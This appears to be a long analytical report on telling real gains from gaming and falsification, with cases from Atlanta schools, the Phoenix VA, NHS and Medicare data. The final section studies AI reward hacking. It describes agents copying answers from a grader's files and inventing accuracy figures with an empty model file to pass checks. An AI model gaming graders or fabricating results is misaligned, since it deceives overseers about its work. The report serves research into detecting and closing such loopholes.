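A teacher who urged pupils to check their answers might explain unusual erasures in one class, but hardly in half a city's schools. The state produced this analysis in February 2010, and erasures fell in that year's tests. *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011) treats the drop as confirmation. Pupils who had erased answers in 2009 because they were careful would have had no reason to stop checking their work in 2010.

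The investigators then held more than 2,100 interviews. They found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 educators, including 38 principals. Of the 178, 82 confessed. The investigators wrote that the erasure analysis was by then "no longer a mere red flag" (quoted in Education Week, 2011). The governor had asked that honest witnesses not face criminal prosecution, which gave people a reason to talk. But those who admitted cheating still risked professional penalties, so it is unlikely that many confessed falsely.

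The confessions were slow to come. The governor's office says there were clear warnings by early 2006. One educator who reported cheating to the district was reprimanded, and the district quickly cleared the people he had accused.

### False dates and paper lists in Phoenix

In Chicago and Atlanta, people changed records after the event, but staff at the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, often entered the wrong information from the start. The hospital belongs to the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which wanted patients to get appointments within 14 days.

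The VA measured an existing patient's wait from the "desired date", which its policy defined as the day the patient wanted to be seen, whether or not a slot was free. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) explains how schedulers understated waits. If a veteran wanted to be seen on 5 March and the first free slot was on 10 April, the actual wait was 36 days. The scheduler would offer the April slot, leave the booking program, start again and enter 10 April as the desired date, making the recorded wait zero.

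Two-thirds of existing patients' primary care appointments showed a wait of zero days. This was suspicious but not conclusive, since some patients do get the day they ask for. The schedulers explained the figure when the inspectors questioned them: 30 of the 40 schedulers and supervisors asked said they based the desired date on what was available.

A new patient's official wait began only when a scheduler created an appointment or put the patient on the electronic waiting list. Staff printed out some requests and kept them in their desks for days or weeks. If a veteran called on 1 March and a scheduler created an appointment on 1 May for 20 May, the official wait was 19 days, but the veteran had waited 80. The 19-day figure is correct under the rule for when a wait begins, so this practice looks more like gaming than fabrication, although VA policy prohibited paper lists.

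The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) found that a sample of 226 new patients had waited an average of 115 days for a primary care appointment, compared with 24 days in the official data. At least a quarter of them had received other care at the hospital in the meantime, such as emergency treatment. The inspectors later found over 3,500 veterans who were waiting for appointments but were not on the official list, which had about 1,400 people on it in April 2014.

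Some of this may have been confusion. Only about half of the primary care schedulers had completed their training, and ten of the 30 said they had been taught to use the next free slot. But 11 staff said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or had been told to, by changing the desired date but not the appointment. Senior managers knew about the practices, which regional reviews had criticised in 2012 and 2013. The hospital's director received a pay rise and an $8,495 award after claiming large improvements in access, and the VA later withdrew both.

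### Error and deceit on English waiting lists

English auditors had to decide how many incorrect records had been deliberately falsified. Nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, for very different lengths of time. The adjustments at one London trust lasted from 1996 to November 2000, while those at another took place in a single month (Hansard, 2002). Bevan and Hood report that five of the nine cases emerged only after outside pressure.

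NHS hospitals could suspend patients from the waiting list, for example while they were too ill for surgery, and could abuse this to hide long waits. The National Audit Office's *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* recommended a closer look at trusts that had suspended more than 10% of their patients and had more than 2% waiting over a year. Thirteen trusts met both conditions. As in Chicago, using two signals keeps the number of suspects manageable, but a trust that meets both may still have good reasons for its figures.

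The Audit Commission's 2002 spot checks found three cases of deliberate misreporting, but honest mistakes seem to have been far more common. Bevan and Hood report that 19 of the 41 trusts had reporting errors, while The Independent's *Waiting list figures fixed in bid to hit NHS targets* gives 22. According to Digital Health's *Poor IT Systems Contributing to NHS Waiting List Errors* (2003), the commission found that computer problems may have contributed to errors at over half the sites.

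The three deliberate cases are only a rough guide to how common deception was across the health service. Even if the 41 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 20%. The checks would also have missed any deception that left the paperwork consistent.

### Chinese air readings before and after automation

Changing who keeps the record can also expose falsification, as it did when New York moved the marking of its Regents exams out of pupils' own schools. China made a similar change for air pollution readings, which cities used to report themselves. The government judged local officials partly by the number of "blue-sky days", when a pollution index was 100 or below. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for an unnatural break at 100 in readings from 2001 to 2010 and found one in about half the cities.

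Such a break shows only the manipulation around the cut-off. Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied cities that switched to automatic monitors, which left local officials less opportunity to alter the data. Reported concentrations of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about 26% too low.

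Cities switched instruments on different dates, so a spell of bad weather is a poor explanation for the rise in readings. But a new instrument can give higher readings than an old one even if everyone has been honest. Running both side by side for a few months, with outsiders operating the old one, would show how much of the rise came from the equipment.

### Who did it, and whether they meant to

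A suspicious pattern rarely identifies the person responsible. In Chicago, a teacher, a principal or the person in charge of testing could have changed the answers. Individual teachers appeared to be responsible in most cases, but retests in at least two schools suggested that administrators were responsible. The Atlanta investigators believed, based on the erasures, that many more people had cheated than they could name.

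Patterns also do not separate lies from mistakes very well. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* describes an audit, prompted by complaints from whistle-blowers in 2006, which found that six of 31 English ambulance trusts had recorded their response times inaccurately. Some had failed to synchronise the switchboard's clocks with the paramedics' clocks, which could easily be an oversight. Others had changed the urgency of a call after the job was over, which is much harder to do by accident. The direction of the errors is a useful check, because badly set clocks should make some trusts look slower than they are, and people who are cheating have no reason to do that.

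A retest can settle whether a gain was real, because pupils who have learned something should still know it a few weeks later. Similarly, someone can rerun a program to check a result that an AI agent reported. But nobody can repeat a patient's wait in an emergency department. To check events like that, investigators need the original records, such as call logs, appointment requests or earlier versions of a computer file, and these may not survive. Staff in Phoenix destroyed the printed requests after dealing with them, partly because they contained personal information, so the inspectors could not find out who those veterans were or whether they had ever seen a doctor.

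Testimony is often the only direct evidence of intent. A scheduler can say that a supervisor told them to change a date, which the changed date alone would not show. But witnesses may protect themselves or blame a rival, so their accounts are most convincing when they match emails, edit logs or the accounts of people who had no chance to agree on a story.

Official figures can also be checked against patients' own accounts, but a disagreement does not prove falsification. Bevan and Hood note that in 2004/05, English hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, while only 77% of surveyed patients said they had left in that time. Some hospitals may have falsified their times, but patients may also have misremembered, or counted from when they arrived instead of when a receptionist registered them. Matching individual patients' answers to their hospital records,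 including the time of arrival, would help show which explanation was right.

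## Splitting a reported gain into its parts

Patients' accounts can differ from hospital records for several reasons, and most other signs of trouble are just as ambiguous. If a gain does not appear on a second measure, the cause may be coaching, relabelled cases or altered records. A cluster of cases just inside a time limit may mean that staff sped up cases that were about to exceed it, or that someone changed the recorded times. An outsider has to combine signs, because mechanisms that look alike on one test usually look different on another.

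The table sets out what each mechanism predicts. Gaming has two rows because coaching leaves different traces from changes in who or what counts.

| Mechanism | Second measure | Unmeasured work | Shape at the cut-off | Figures under fixed definitions | Original records | When the reward ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Rises | Holds steady or improves | The whole distribution moves | Gain remains | Match the report | Gain lasts if the better method does |
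| Effort shifting | Rises | Falls | Bunching if only near-misses get the effort | Gain remains | Match the report | Gain fades as staff return to other work |
| Gaming by coaching | Rises little | May lose time | No particular shape | Gain remains | Match the report | Gain fades once the drilling stops |
| Gaming by recounting or relabelling | Rises little | Excluded cases may lose out | Bunching if the organisation stops at the target | Gain shrinks or vanishes | Show the real events under other labels | Old labels return |
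| Falsification | Rises little | Little change | Often a narrow spike | Gain may survive, if reviewers rely on the false record | Contradict the report | Gain vanishes |

Real improvement and effort shifting can have the same entries in every column except unmeasured work. The last column is the easiest to misread, because honest work may also stop when nobody pays for the time it takes.

Most reported gains have more than one cause, and the predictions apply separately to the part due to each. If another measure confirms one-third of a gain, an outsider still has to explain the other two-thirds, which may have several causes.

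### Readmissions after Medicare's penalties

American researchers have tried to divide up the fall in hospital readmissions more thoroughly than almost any other reported gain. In March 2010, the Affordable Care Act created a programme to penalise hospitals if too many of their Medicare patients returned within 30 days of discharge. The penalties began in October 2012 and covered patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. They could cost a hospital up to 1% of its Medicare payments at first, and later 3%. Most of the fall in readmission rates came between the passing of the law and the first penalties.

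Better care could have kept more patients well at home. But hospitals could also have treated returning patients without admitting them, or recorded more illnesses, which would make the same number of readmissions look better.

Recorded illnesses matter because Medicare compares a hospital's readmissions with the number it would expect from patients as old and as ill as that hospital's. Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, used a simple version of this adjustment:

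adjusted rate = average rate over the whole period × (actual rate ÷ predicted rate)

Suppose all three rates on the right are 20%. If doctors then record extra diagnoses that raise the predicted rate to 21%, the adjusted rate falls to 20 × 20/21, or about 19%, even though the same number of patients come back.

The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* summarises a study by Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that recorded secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at hospitals in the programme and by 20% at others. According to Ody and colleagues, higher risk scores accounted for most of the fall in adjusted readmissions in that study. Ibrahim's team could not tell whether hospitals were exaggerating how ill their patients were or the patients really were sicker.

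Ody and colleagues proposed a more mundane explanation. Until the end of 2010, Medicare's electronic claim form had room for only nine or ten diagnoses, and from January 2011 it had room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later, 70% listed eleven or more. Patients are unlikely to have become so much sicker in two months, and hospitals are unlikely to have started exaggerating on that scale so quickly. Gaming would also have been difficult, because the risk scores left out many diagnoses that hospitals recorded only during the admission being judged.

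The researchers then recalculated the rates using only the first nine codes on every claim. The yearly fall in adjusted readmissions beyond the trend before the law shrank from 1.04 to 0.54 percentage points. By this estimate, 48% of the apparent fall came from the longer form, which had nothing to do with the penalties.

Two later studies dispute the size of this effect. Khera, Altaf and colleagues (2019), in *Isolating Effects of Medicare Code Slot Expansion on Longitudinal Risk Assessment*, found that patients' measured risk of readmission jumped when researchers used only hospital inpatient claims, but did not jump significantly when they added all outpatient and doctors' claims, as Medicare does. Kidney disease that did not fit on the hospital's form would often have been on a doctor's bill already.

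Gilstrap, Wadhera and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Diagnosis Code Expansion and Changes in 30-Day Risk-Adjusted Outcomes*, found that the number of diagnoses on inpatient claims for heart attack and heart failure patients rose by nearly 40%, but the number of broader illness categories used in risk adjustment rose by only about 10%. Many of the extra codes were evidently minor or repeated existing ones. Limiting the codes changed the estimated readmission rates by less than 0.2 points.

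Ody and colleagues used outpatient claims, though Khera and colleagues say they did not use the full set. Ody and colleagues also point out that their rates had a correlation of 0.92 with the official ones, but this shows only that both methods ranked hospitals similarly. If extra codes had lowered every hospital's rate by one point, the ranking would not have changed. The 48% may therefore be right for the rates Ody and colleagues calculated but much too high for the ones Medicare used.

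*Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* notes that in 2011, the same year the form changed, hospitals could start earning payments for adopting electronic health records, which may have captured more detail about each patient.

### Patients who came back but were not admitted

A hospital can also lower its readmission rate by having emergency department staff treat returning patients and send them home, or keep them in a bed for "observation", which does not count as an admission. Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* that the measure still leaves out both kinds of return.

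Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Revisits Have Increased Since Implementation of Program Intended to Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019) reports that emergency visits and observation stays within 30 days of discharge rose by more than readmissions fell. Rishi Wadhera, who led the research, argued that better care alone should have reduced all kinds of returns to hospital. This is good evidence that better care does not fully explain the fall in readmissions, although adding up returns this way counts a brief emergency visit the same as a week on a ward.

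The most direct check is to recount readmissions with observation stays included. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* did this for nearly nine million hospitalisations, counting observation stays both as first visits and as returns. The fall in the readmission rate shrank by 55%, from 1.48 percentage points to 0.66.

The penalties may not have caused the relabelling. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* found that observation stays grew almost as fast for conditions outside the programme as for those inside it. After the penalties began, the gap between the two groups widened by only 0.02 percentage points a month, or about half a point over two years. Most of the growth probably had other causes, unless hospitals changed how they admitted all patients. Either way, the published fall in readmissions overstates how many patients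 stayed out of hospital.

Some hospitals seem to have changed whom they admitted. Hsuan, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department*, linked the programme to a 1.4% decrease in readmissions among discharged patients who came back to an emergency department. They also found a 1.2% decrease for complaints that usually call for admission, which is more worrying because those patients were the most likely to need a bed.

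Treating a patient without admitting them is real improvement if they didn't need admission, and gaming if they did or if they received the same care recorded under another name. Patients' later outcomes help distinguish the two. For heart attack patients, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* found that deaths in the 30 days after discharge stayed flat between 2006 and 2014 while readmissions fell. That makes widespread fatal harm to these patients unlikely, but death rates don't measure pain, anxiety or slower recovery.

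### Why the estimates differ

Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, gives the most complete split, based on differences in the size of the penalty each hospital could expect. Hospitals' responses to the penalty explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions. Better care accounted for about half of the decrease, and the rest came from hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively. If that half refers to the part the penalty caused, the whole fall divides into three roughly equal parts: better care, selective admission and causes unrelated to the penalty. Gupta also found that the penalty reduced deaths from heart attacks, which is hard to explain by selective admission. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the programme reduced readmissions by 5% and deaths within 30 days by 3%.

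| Study | Better care | Fuller coding | Returning patients not admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | About half of the decrease | Not part of the split | The other half |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, as described by Ody and colleagues | No separate estimate | Most of the fall, if higher risk scores reflect coding | No separate estimate |
| Ody and colleagues | At most about half | 48%, because of the longer form | No separate estimate |
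| *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* | At most 45% | No separate estimate | 55%, whatever the reason |

These percentages look incompatible partly because they are shares of different things. Gupta split a fall in readmissions themselves into parts, while Ibrahim and Ody split a fall in the adjusted rate. Extra diagnosis codes can change the adjusted rate, but they can't reduce readmissions.

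A made-up case shows how two of the answers could both be right. Suppose the actual readmission rate falls from 20% to 19% while extra codes raise the predicted rate from 20% to 21%. The adjusted rate falls to 20 × 19/21, or 18.1%. Of that 1.9-point fall, 1.0 point is a real drop in readmissions and 0.9 points, or about 48%, comes from the extra codes. If a third of the real drop came from better care in response to the penalty, that care accounts for 0.33 points, or roughly a sixth of the reported gain. Applying Gupta's "about half" to the adjusted rate would therefore overstate the improvement threefold.

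The studies also disagree about what would have happened without the penalties. Ody and colleagues found that readmissions fell by about the same proportion for other conditions, and at small rural hospitals exempt from the programme, as for targeted patients. Earlier researchers had compared falls in percentage points, which is misleading when groups start from different levels. If every group's readmissions fall by a tenth, a targeted group at 20% drops by two points and a comparison group at 10% drops by one, and the extra point is wrongly attributed to the programme. Ody and colleagues concluded that either the programme had no effect or it reduced readmissions everywhere, by about half as much as people had thought.

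Gupta's estimate relies on the assumption that hospitals with high and low readmissions in 2006–07 followed similar paths until the penalties. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, found that for heart attacks and heart failure the two groups were already on different paths up to three years before the programme took effect, perhaps partly because of regression to the mean. The assumption seemed to hold only for pneumonia.

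Ziedan and Kaestner also doubt that hospitals could have reduced readmissions so much. If 27% of readmissions are preventable, a 10% cut in all readmissions means preventing 37% of the preventable ones, and no single method has consistently worked in trials. They also ran a test based on the penalty formula, under which a hospital is penalised only if it has more readmissions than expected, and the penalty grows with the excess. If penalties change behaviour, the relationship between a hospital's past excess and its later readmissions should change slope at the point where penalties start. They found little effect there. This is strong evidence that a slightly larger penalty makes little difference. However, hospitals on both sides of that point may have worked harder for fear of penalties in the next round, which would leave no change in slope.

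The patients being counted also changed. The programme covers only traditional Medicare, and *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* reports that private plans' share of Medicare patients rose from 19% in 2007 to 54% in 2025. It also reports that people in those plans are healthier in ways their recorded diagnoses do not fully show. As healthier patients leave the count, readmission rates among the rest should rise, which would hide some real improvement.

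The best-supported conclusion is that a large part of the fall came from patients who returned without being admitted. How much came from coding depends on which claims go into the calculation. Some care probably improved, but the studies disagree about whether the penalties caused the improvement.

### Withdrawing the payment

Medicare never removed its penalties, so nobody could see which part of the fall would last without them. The Quality and Outcomes Framework, which paid British general practices for meeting a list of care standards, did drop some of its payments in 2014. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) followed 12 standards that lost their payments and six that kept them, using the electronic records of 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients.

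Performance fell on all 12 unpaid standards in the first year and changed little on the six that still earned money. A general decline in British medicine would probably have affected both groups. But the size of the fall varied enormously:

| Standard that lost its payment | Fall in the first year, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure | 62.3 |
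| Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid | 12.1 |
| Controlled cholesterol in patients with heart disease | 10.7 |

Doctors have to record advice by hand, whereas laboratory results enter the record automatically. A doctor can therefore keep giving advice but stop recording it, while a missing thyroid result nearly always means the test wasn't done. Minchin and colleagues conclude that the decline was partly in documentation and partly in care.

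If advice had declined as much as thyroid testing, about 12 of the 62 points would be lost care and the other 50 a drop in recording. That is only a guess, because a conversation about exercise is easier to skip than a routine blood test. Doctors may still have been giving advice without recording it, which would make the old figures true and the new ones too low, or they may earlier have been recording advice they never gave, which would make the old figures false. Asking a random sample of patients, before and after the payments stopped, whether anyone had talked to them about diet or smoking would help to distinguish these explanations.

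The Jersey Evening Post reports that performance on all 12 standards was still significantly lower three years later, with reductions among the clinical tests ranging from 9.2% for thyroid function to 37.5% for a blood-sugar test given to people with serious mental illness. The payments had evidently led to some real testing, but had not made it a lasting habit. Real and false improvements can both end when the payments do, so stopping payment helps tell them apart only when some of the records do not depend on the person who was paid.

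### Later lives of Texas pupils

Outcomes that occur years after the reward are also difficult to manipulate. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, used such outcomes to re-examine Texas, where scores on the state test had risen far faster than on the national one. They followed five cohorts of students who started high school between 1995 and 1999, and checked their college records and earnings at about age 25.

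To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed a minimum share of pupils in each main group to pass each tenth-grade exam. The minimum was 25% in 1995 and rose by five points a year until it reached 50%. A school could therefore be safe one year and at risk the next without any change in its pupils, so the researchers could compare year groups within the same school. They assigned every pupil to the first high school they attended, so a school could not improve its results by pushing pupils out.

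Pressure to avoid the lowest rating did weak pupils lasting good, although their scores could have been somewhat inflated. Those who had failed an eighth-grade exam were 4.7 percentage points more likely to pass the tenth-grade mathematics exam on time, 1.9 points more likely to attend a four-year college and 1.3 points more likely to earn a degree. They also earned $298 more a year at age 25.

Pressure to win the higher "Recognized" rating harmed similar pupils. They were 1.8 percentage points less likely to attend a four-year college and earned $748 less at age 25. They were also 2.4 percentage points more likely to be newly placed in special education, compared with a usual rate of only 2%. After placement, their scores no longer counted towards the rating, but they also no longer had to pass the exam to graduate, and they completed fewer mathematics courses.

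Schools at risk of the lowest rating were less able to improve their results by moving pupils into special education than schools close to the higher rating. A typical school at risk of the lowest rating had 212 pupils in a year group, and roughly 90 of them had failed eighth-grade mathematics. It could hardly place them all in special education, so it had to teach them. A typical school close to the higher rating had 114 pupils, of whom about 18 had failed, and placing a handful in special education could be enough. The harm disappeared when the researchers accounted for special-education placement, which supports this explanation.

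Long-run outcomes show whether people benefited, but they do not distinguish coaching from falsified scores, since neither would leave a pupil better off at 25. They also arrive too late for anyone deciding whether to trust this year's figures. Because every school in the study was under the same system, the results do not show whether the system benefited Texas pupils overall.

### Patients' memories and hospital clocks

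A quicker check is to ask the people who received the service. English hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours in 2004/05, but the figure from that year's patient survey was 77%.

Small errors could produce much of that 19-point gap, because so many patients left just before the limit. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 74 left within three and a half hours, 22 left in the next half-hour and four stayed longer. One of the 22 might have queued for ten minutes before a receptionist started the clock, then left when it showed 3 hours 55 minutes, after more than four hours there. Another might remember "nearly four hours" as "over four". If half of the 22 reported a stay of over four hours for either reason, the survey would show 85% leaving within the limit.

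To reach 77%, though, 19 of the 22 would have to report going over the limit, and none of the four late patients could mistakenly report staying within it. With these invented numbers, memory and definition easily explain part of the gap, but it is hard to explain all of it that way. Gruber and colleagues' check of final digits suggested that hospitals miscoded less than 1% of recorded times, but it covered 2011 to 2013, so it cannot establish what happened in 2004.

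Investigators who match answers to records can use patients who left after about two hours as a comparison, because staff had no reason to alter their times. If these patients typically remember 15 minutes more than the record shows, and so do patients recorded as leaving just before four hours, the cause is probably memory or the starting time. If the near-four-hour group instead remembers an extra hour, the hospital's times are suspect.

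### Dividing the 180 patients

We can now explain why the hypothetical emergency department's monthly figure rose from 770 patients to 950. The hospital's and ambulance service's records contain the information missing from the two published totals.

Investigators should remove false records first. The computer's edit log shows that staff changed 33 departure times, which reduced the recorded stays from over four hours to under four. Pharmacy and transport records support eight of these changes as honest corrections and contradict the other 25. Removing those 25 leaves 925 patients.

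The ambulance service's log records when each vehicle reached the hospital. If we measure every patient's time from that moment in both months, 35 of the 925 exceeded four hours and the other 890 left within the limit.

The clinic's appointment book shows that the hospital cancelled follow-up sessions on ten days, and the staff rota shows that the clinic's doctors worked in the emergency department instead. On those days, the department treated four more patients a day within four hours than on similar days when the sessions ran, which makes 40 more patients in total.

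| Record | Patients explained | Mechanism | Gain still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | – | – | 180 |
| Edit log, checked against pharmacy and transport records | 25 | Falsification | 155 |
| Ambulance arrival times | 35 | Gaming | 120 |
| Clinic volumes and staff rota | 40 | Effort shifting | 80 |

The remaining 80 are the real improvement. This assumes that the same checks on the earlier month found no altered times, queues outside or cancelled clinics. If 10 of the original 770 records had also been false, false records would have increased by 15 rather than 25, and 10 more patients would need another explanation.

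The 40 is less certain than the 25 and the 35, because the logs show which patients make up those two groups, but nobody can identify the patients whom the clinic doctors helped. If the true difference was between three and five patients a day, effort shifting accounts for 30 to 50 patients and real improvement for 70 to 90. The comparison would also understate the doctors' contribution if managers cancelled clinics on the days when the department was under the most strain.

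The 80 are a remainder, so they include anything the investigators did not think to check. If a surgical ward also lost nurses to the emergency department, some of the 80 belong with the 40. So the investigators should look for a cause large enough to produce the improvement, such as a faster laboratory or extra staff paid for with new money, and check that other wards kept their staff. They should also find out how long the clinic's patients waited beyond the dates their doctors had chosen, because treating the 40 sooner caused that delay.

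## Kinds of reward hacking and where each belongs

A rise in an AI model's score can have mixed causes, as the emergency department's 180 extra patients did. Training scores also have a more direct effect than a hospital's targets, because they change the model itself, whereas a manager who misses a target may lose a job.

In *reinforcement learning*, a common training method, a model attempts tasks many times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose 100 attempts at a programming task include 30 that work properly, one that uses a trick to pass without working, and 69 that fail. If the 31 that pass all get full marks, training encourages the trick along with the genuine solutions. If the trick also works on tasks that the model cannot yet solve, it may eventually become more common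 than genuine solutions.

Developers build graders from human judgements, labels from another AI, or programs that check the output, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). They cannot directly score what they want, such as code that works for every user, so they score a stand-in, such as the share of tests the code passes. Researchers call the stand-in the *proxy reward* and the goal the *true reward*. The proxy is a performance measure, and the true reward is performance across its domain.

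*Reward hacking* is getting a high score from a grader without doing what its designers meant it to reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term only for exploits that a model learns in training, and calls the same behaviour in a finished model *specification gaming*. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward hacking" for both, and the term has that broader meaning here.

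### When a proxy can be hacked

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Writing *J* for the total reward that a policy can expect, this means there are policies π and π′ for which

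*J*(proxy, π) < *J*(proxy, π′) and *J*(true, π) > *J*(true, π′)

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |

A robot that switches from the first policy to the second raises its score but leaves the house dirtier. If the owner rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, no pair of policies has this problem, because the one unrewarded room can never outweigh a rewarded one.

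That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads averages half a point under both rewards. One that always cleans the kitchen gets zero proxy reward and one point of true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that once every random policy is allowed, any pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them scores all policies the same or both rank all policies identically.

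Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that almost every useful measure is hackable by this standard. They start instead from a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving, and require a proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that policy. For example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy breaks the correlation and leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

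This definition fits measures that worked until somebody attached stakes to them, but it misses gains that are only partly real. Suppose training raises a model's proxy score from 50 to 90 and its true performance from 50 to 55. Laidlaw and colleagues would not count that as reward hacking, because the model has improved, even though 35 of the 40 points it gained on the proxy don't reflect better performance.

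Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, recorded a clear case of the two rewards diverging. They trained coding models on an incomplete set of tests with deliberate loopholes and held back a complete set. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 of training and then fell to 12%. Anyone who saw only the training score would have thought the model was still improving.

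### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Unlike that experiment, which planted its loopholes, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested how often finished models take shortcuts of a kind that ordinary testing leaves open. It ran 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as *agents*, meaning they could run commands and edit files. The agents worked on four families of tasks: preparing data and training a prediction model on it, searching logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Every task had an honest solution, but the agents could also read grading scripts and other useful files.

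Thaman scored each run twice. A grader outside the agent's workspace recalculated the answer to check it, and a set of rules searched the command log for six kinds of exploit. The table below adds a final column to Thaman's scheme.

| Thaman's category | What the agent does | Nearest human response |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Takes the answer from a file that is not part of the task | Gaming, like seeing the exam questions in advance |
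| Tampering | Changes the grader, its settings or its data | Falsification |
| Sequence manipulation | Skips required steps or forges the files they should produce | Falsification, if it forges anything |
| Proxy gaming and parser exploits | Satisfies a shallow format check or a stand-in metric | Gaming |
| Special-casing | Passes the visible tests without solving the general problem | Gaming, up to a threshold |
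| Denial of evaluation | Stalls or crashes the grader to avoid a low score | Selective counting |

In one episode, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain request identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. It used two commands, one to list the folder's contents, where it found an index that belonged to the grader, and one to copy the identifiers from that index. The answer was correct, but Thaman's rules recorded a leakage exploit. When Thaman removed the index, the same agent solved the task honestly, so it was able to do the task without the shortcut.

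In another episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a prediction model. It read the script that checked submissions and found that the script looked only for three accuracy figures and a model file, without opening the file. The agent invented three plausible figures and saved an empty file as the model. The submission passed the automated checks and failed only when the outside grader recalculated the results. In its written reasoning, the agent described the decision as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

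Thaman counts this as sequence manipulation because the agent skipped the training step. In the terms used for hospitals and schools, it is fabrication because the figures describe an evaluation that never took place.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Given the number of runs, the true rates for the two Claude models could be as high as 1.3%. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training as R1-Zero but was then trained mainly on example answers, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to the difference, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

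Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding loopholes. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 commands instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, which could be chance for a single model, and R1-Zero's rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. A low exploit rate on easier tasks is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave when honest work takes more steps.

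Closing the loopholes had a much larger effect. Thaman tried four changes:

- moving files that were not needed for the task out of reach
- varying file names and codes from run to run
- checking that each step had really taken place
- protecting the grader and making it reject malformed output

Each of these alone cut the average exploit rate of 6.5% by between 20% and 42%. Together they cut it to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved correctly fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Invented results had never counted as correct, so the steady success rate mainly suggests that agents that had copied correct answers could usually have found them without copying.

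The true rates may be higher than the reported ones. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no missed exploits, but a sample of 50 cannot rule out a miss rate of about 6%, nearly as high as the average exploit rate. Newer models have also superseded all 13, and *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the newer ones cheated frequently on a different set of tasks. Thaman's percentages are best used to compare models and conditions of that time.

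### Effort shifting and the over-optimised proxy

Others have compared reward hacking with human responses to targets. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), for example, places it under Goodhart's law, beside teaching to the test and the ways banks work around capital requirements. The most developed comparison concerns effort shifting. Wang and Huang derive it from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026). The pairings in the later rows of the table below are original to this report, and some fit better than others.

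Wang and Huang assume that a grader covers only some of the qualities that matter and that a model has limited effort, such as computing time, to divide among all of them. Let *w* be how much the developers value a quality and *r* how strongly the grader rewards it. Let *k*, between 0 and 1, be how far the grader drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to what the developers really want. The model then behaves as if it gave each quality this weight:

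- graded quality: *kr* + (1 − *k*)*w*
- ungraded quality: (1 − *k*)*w*

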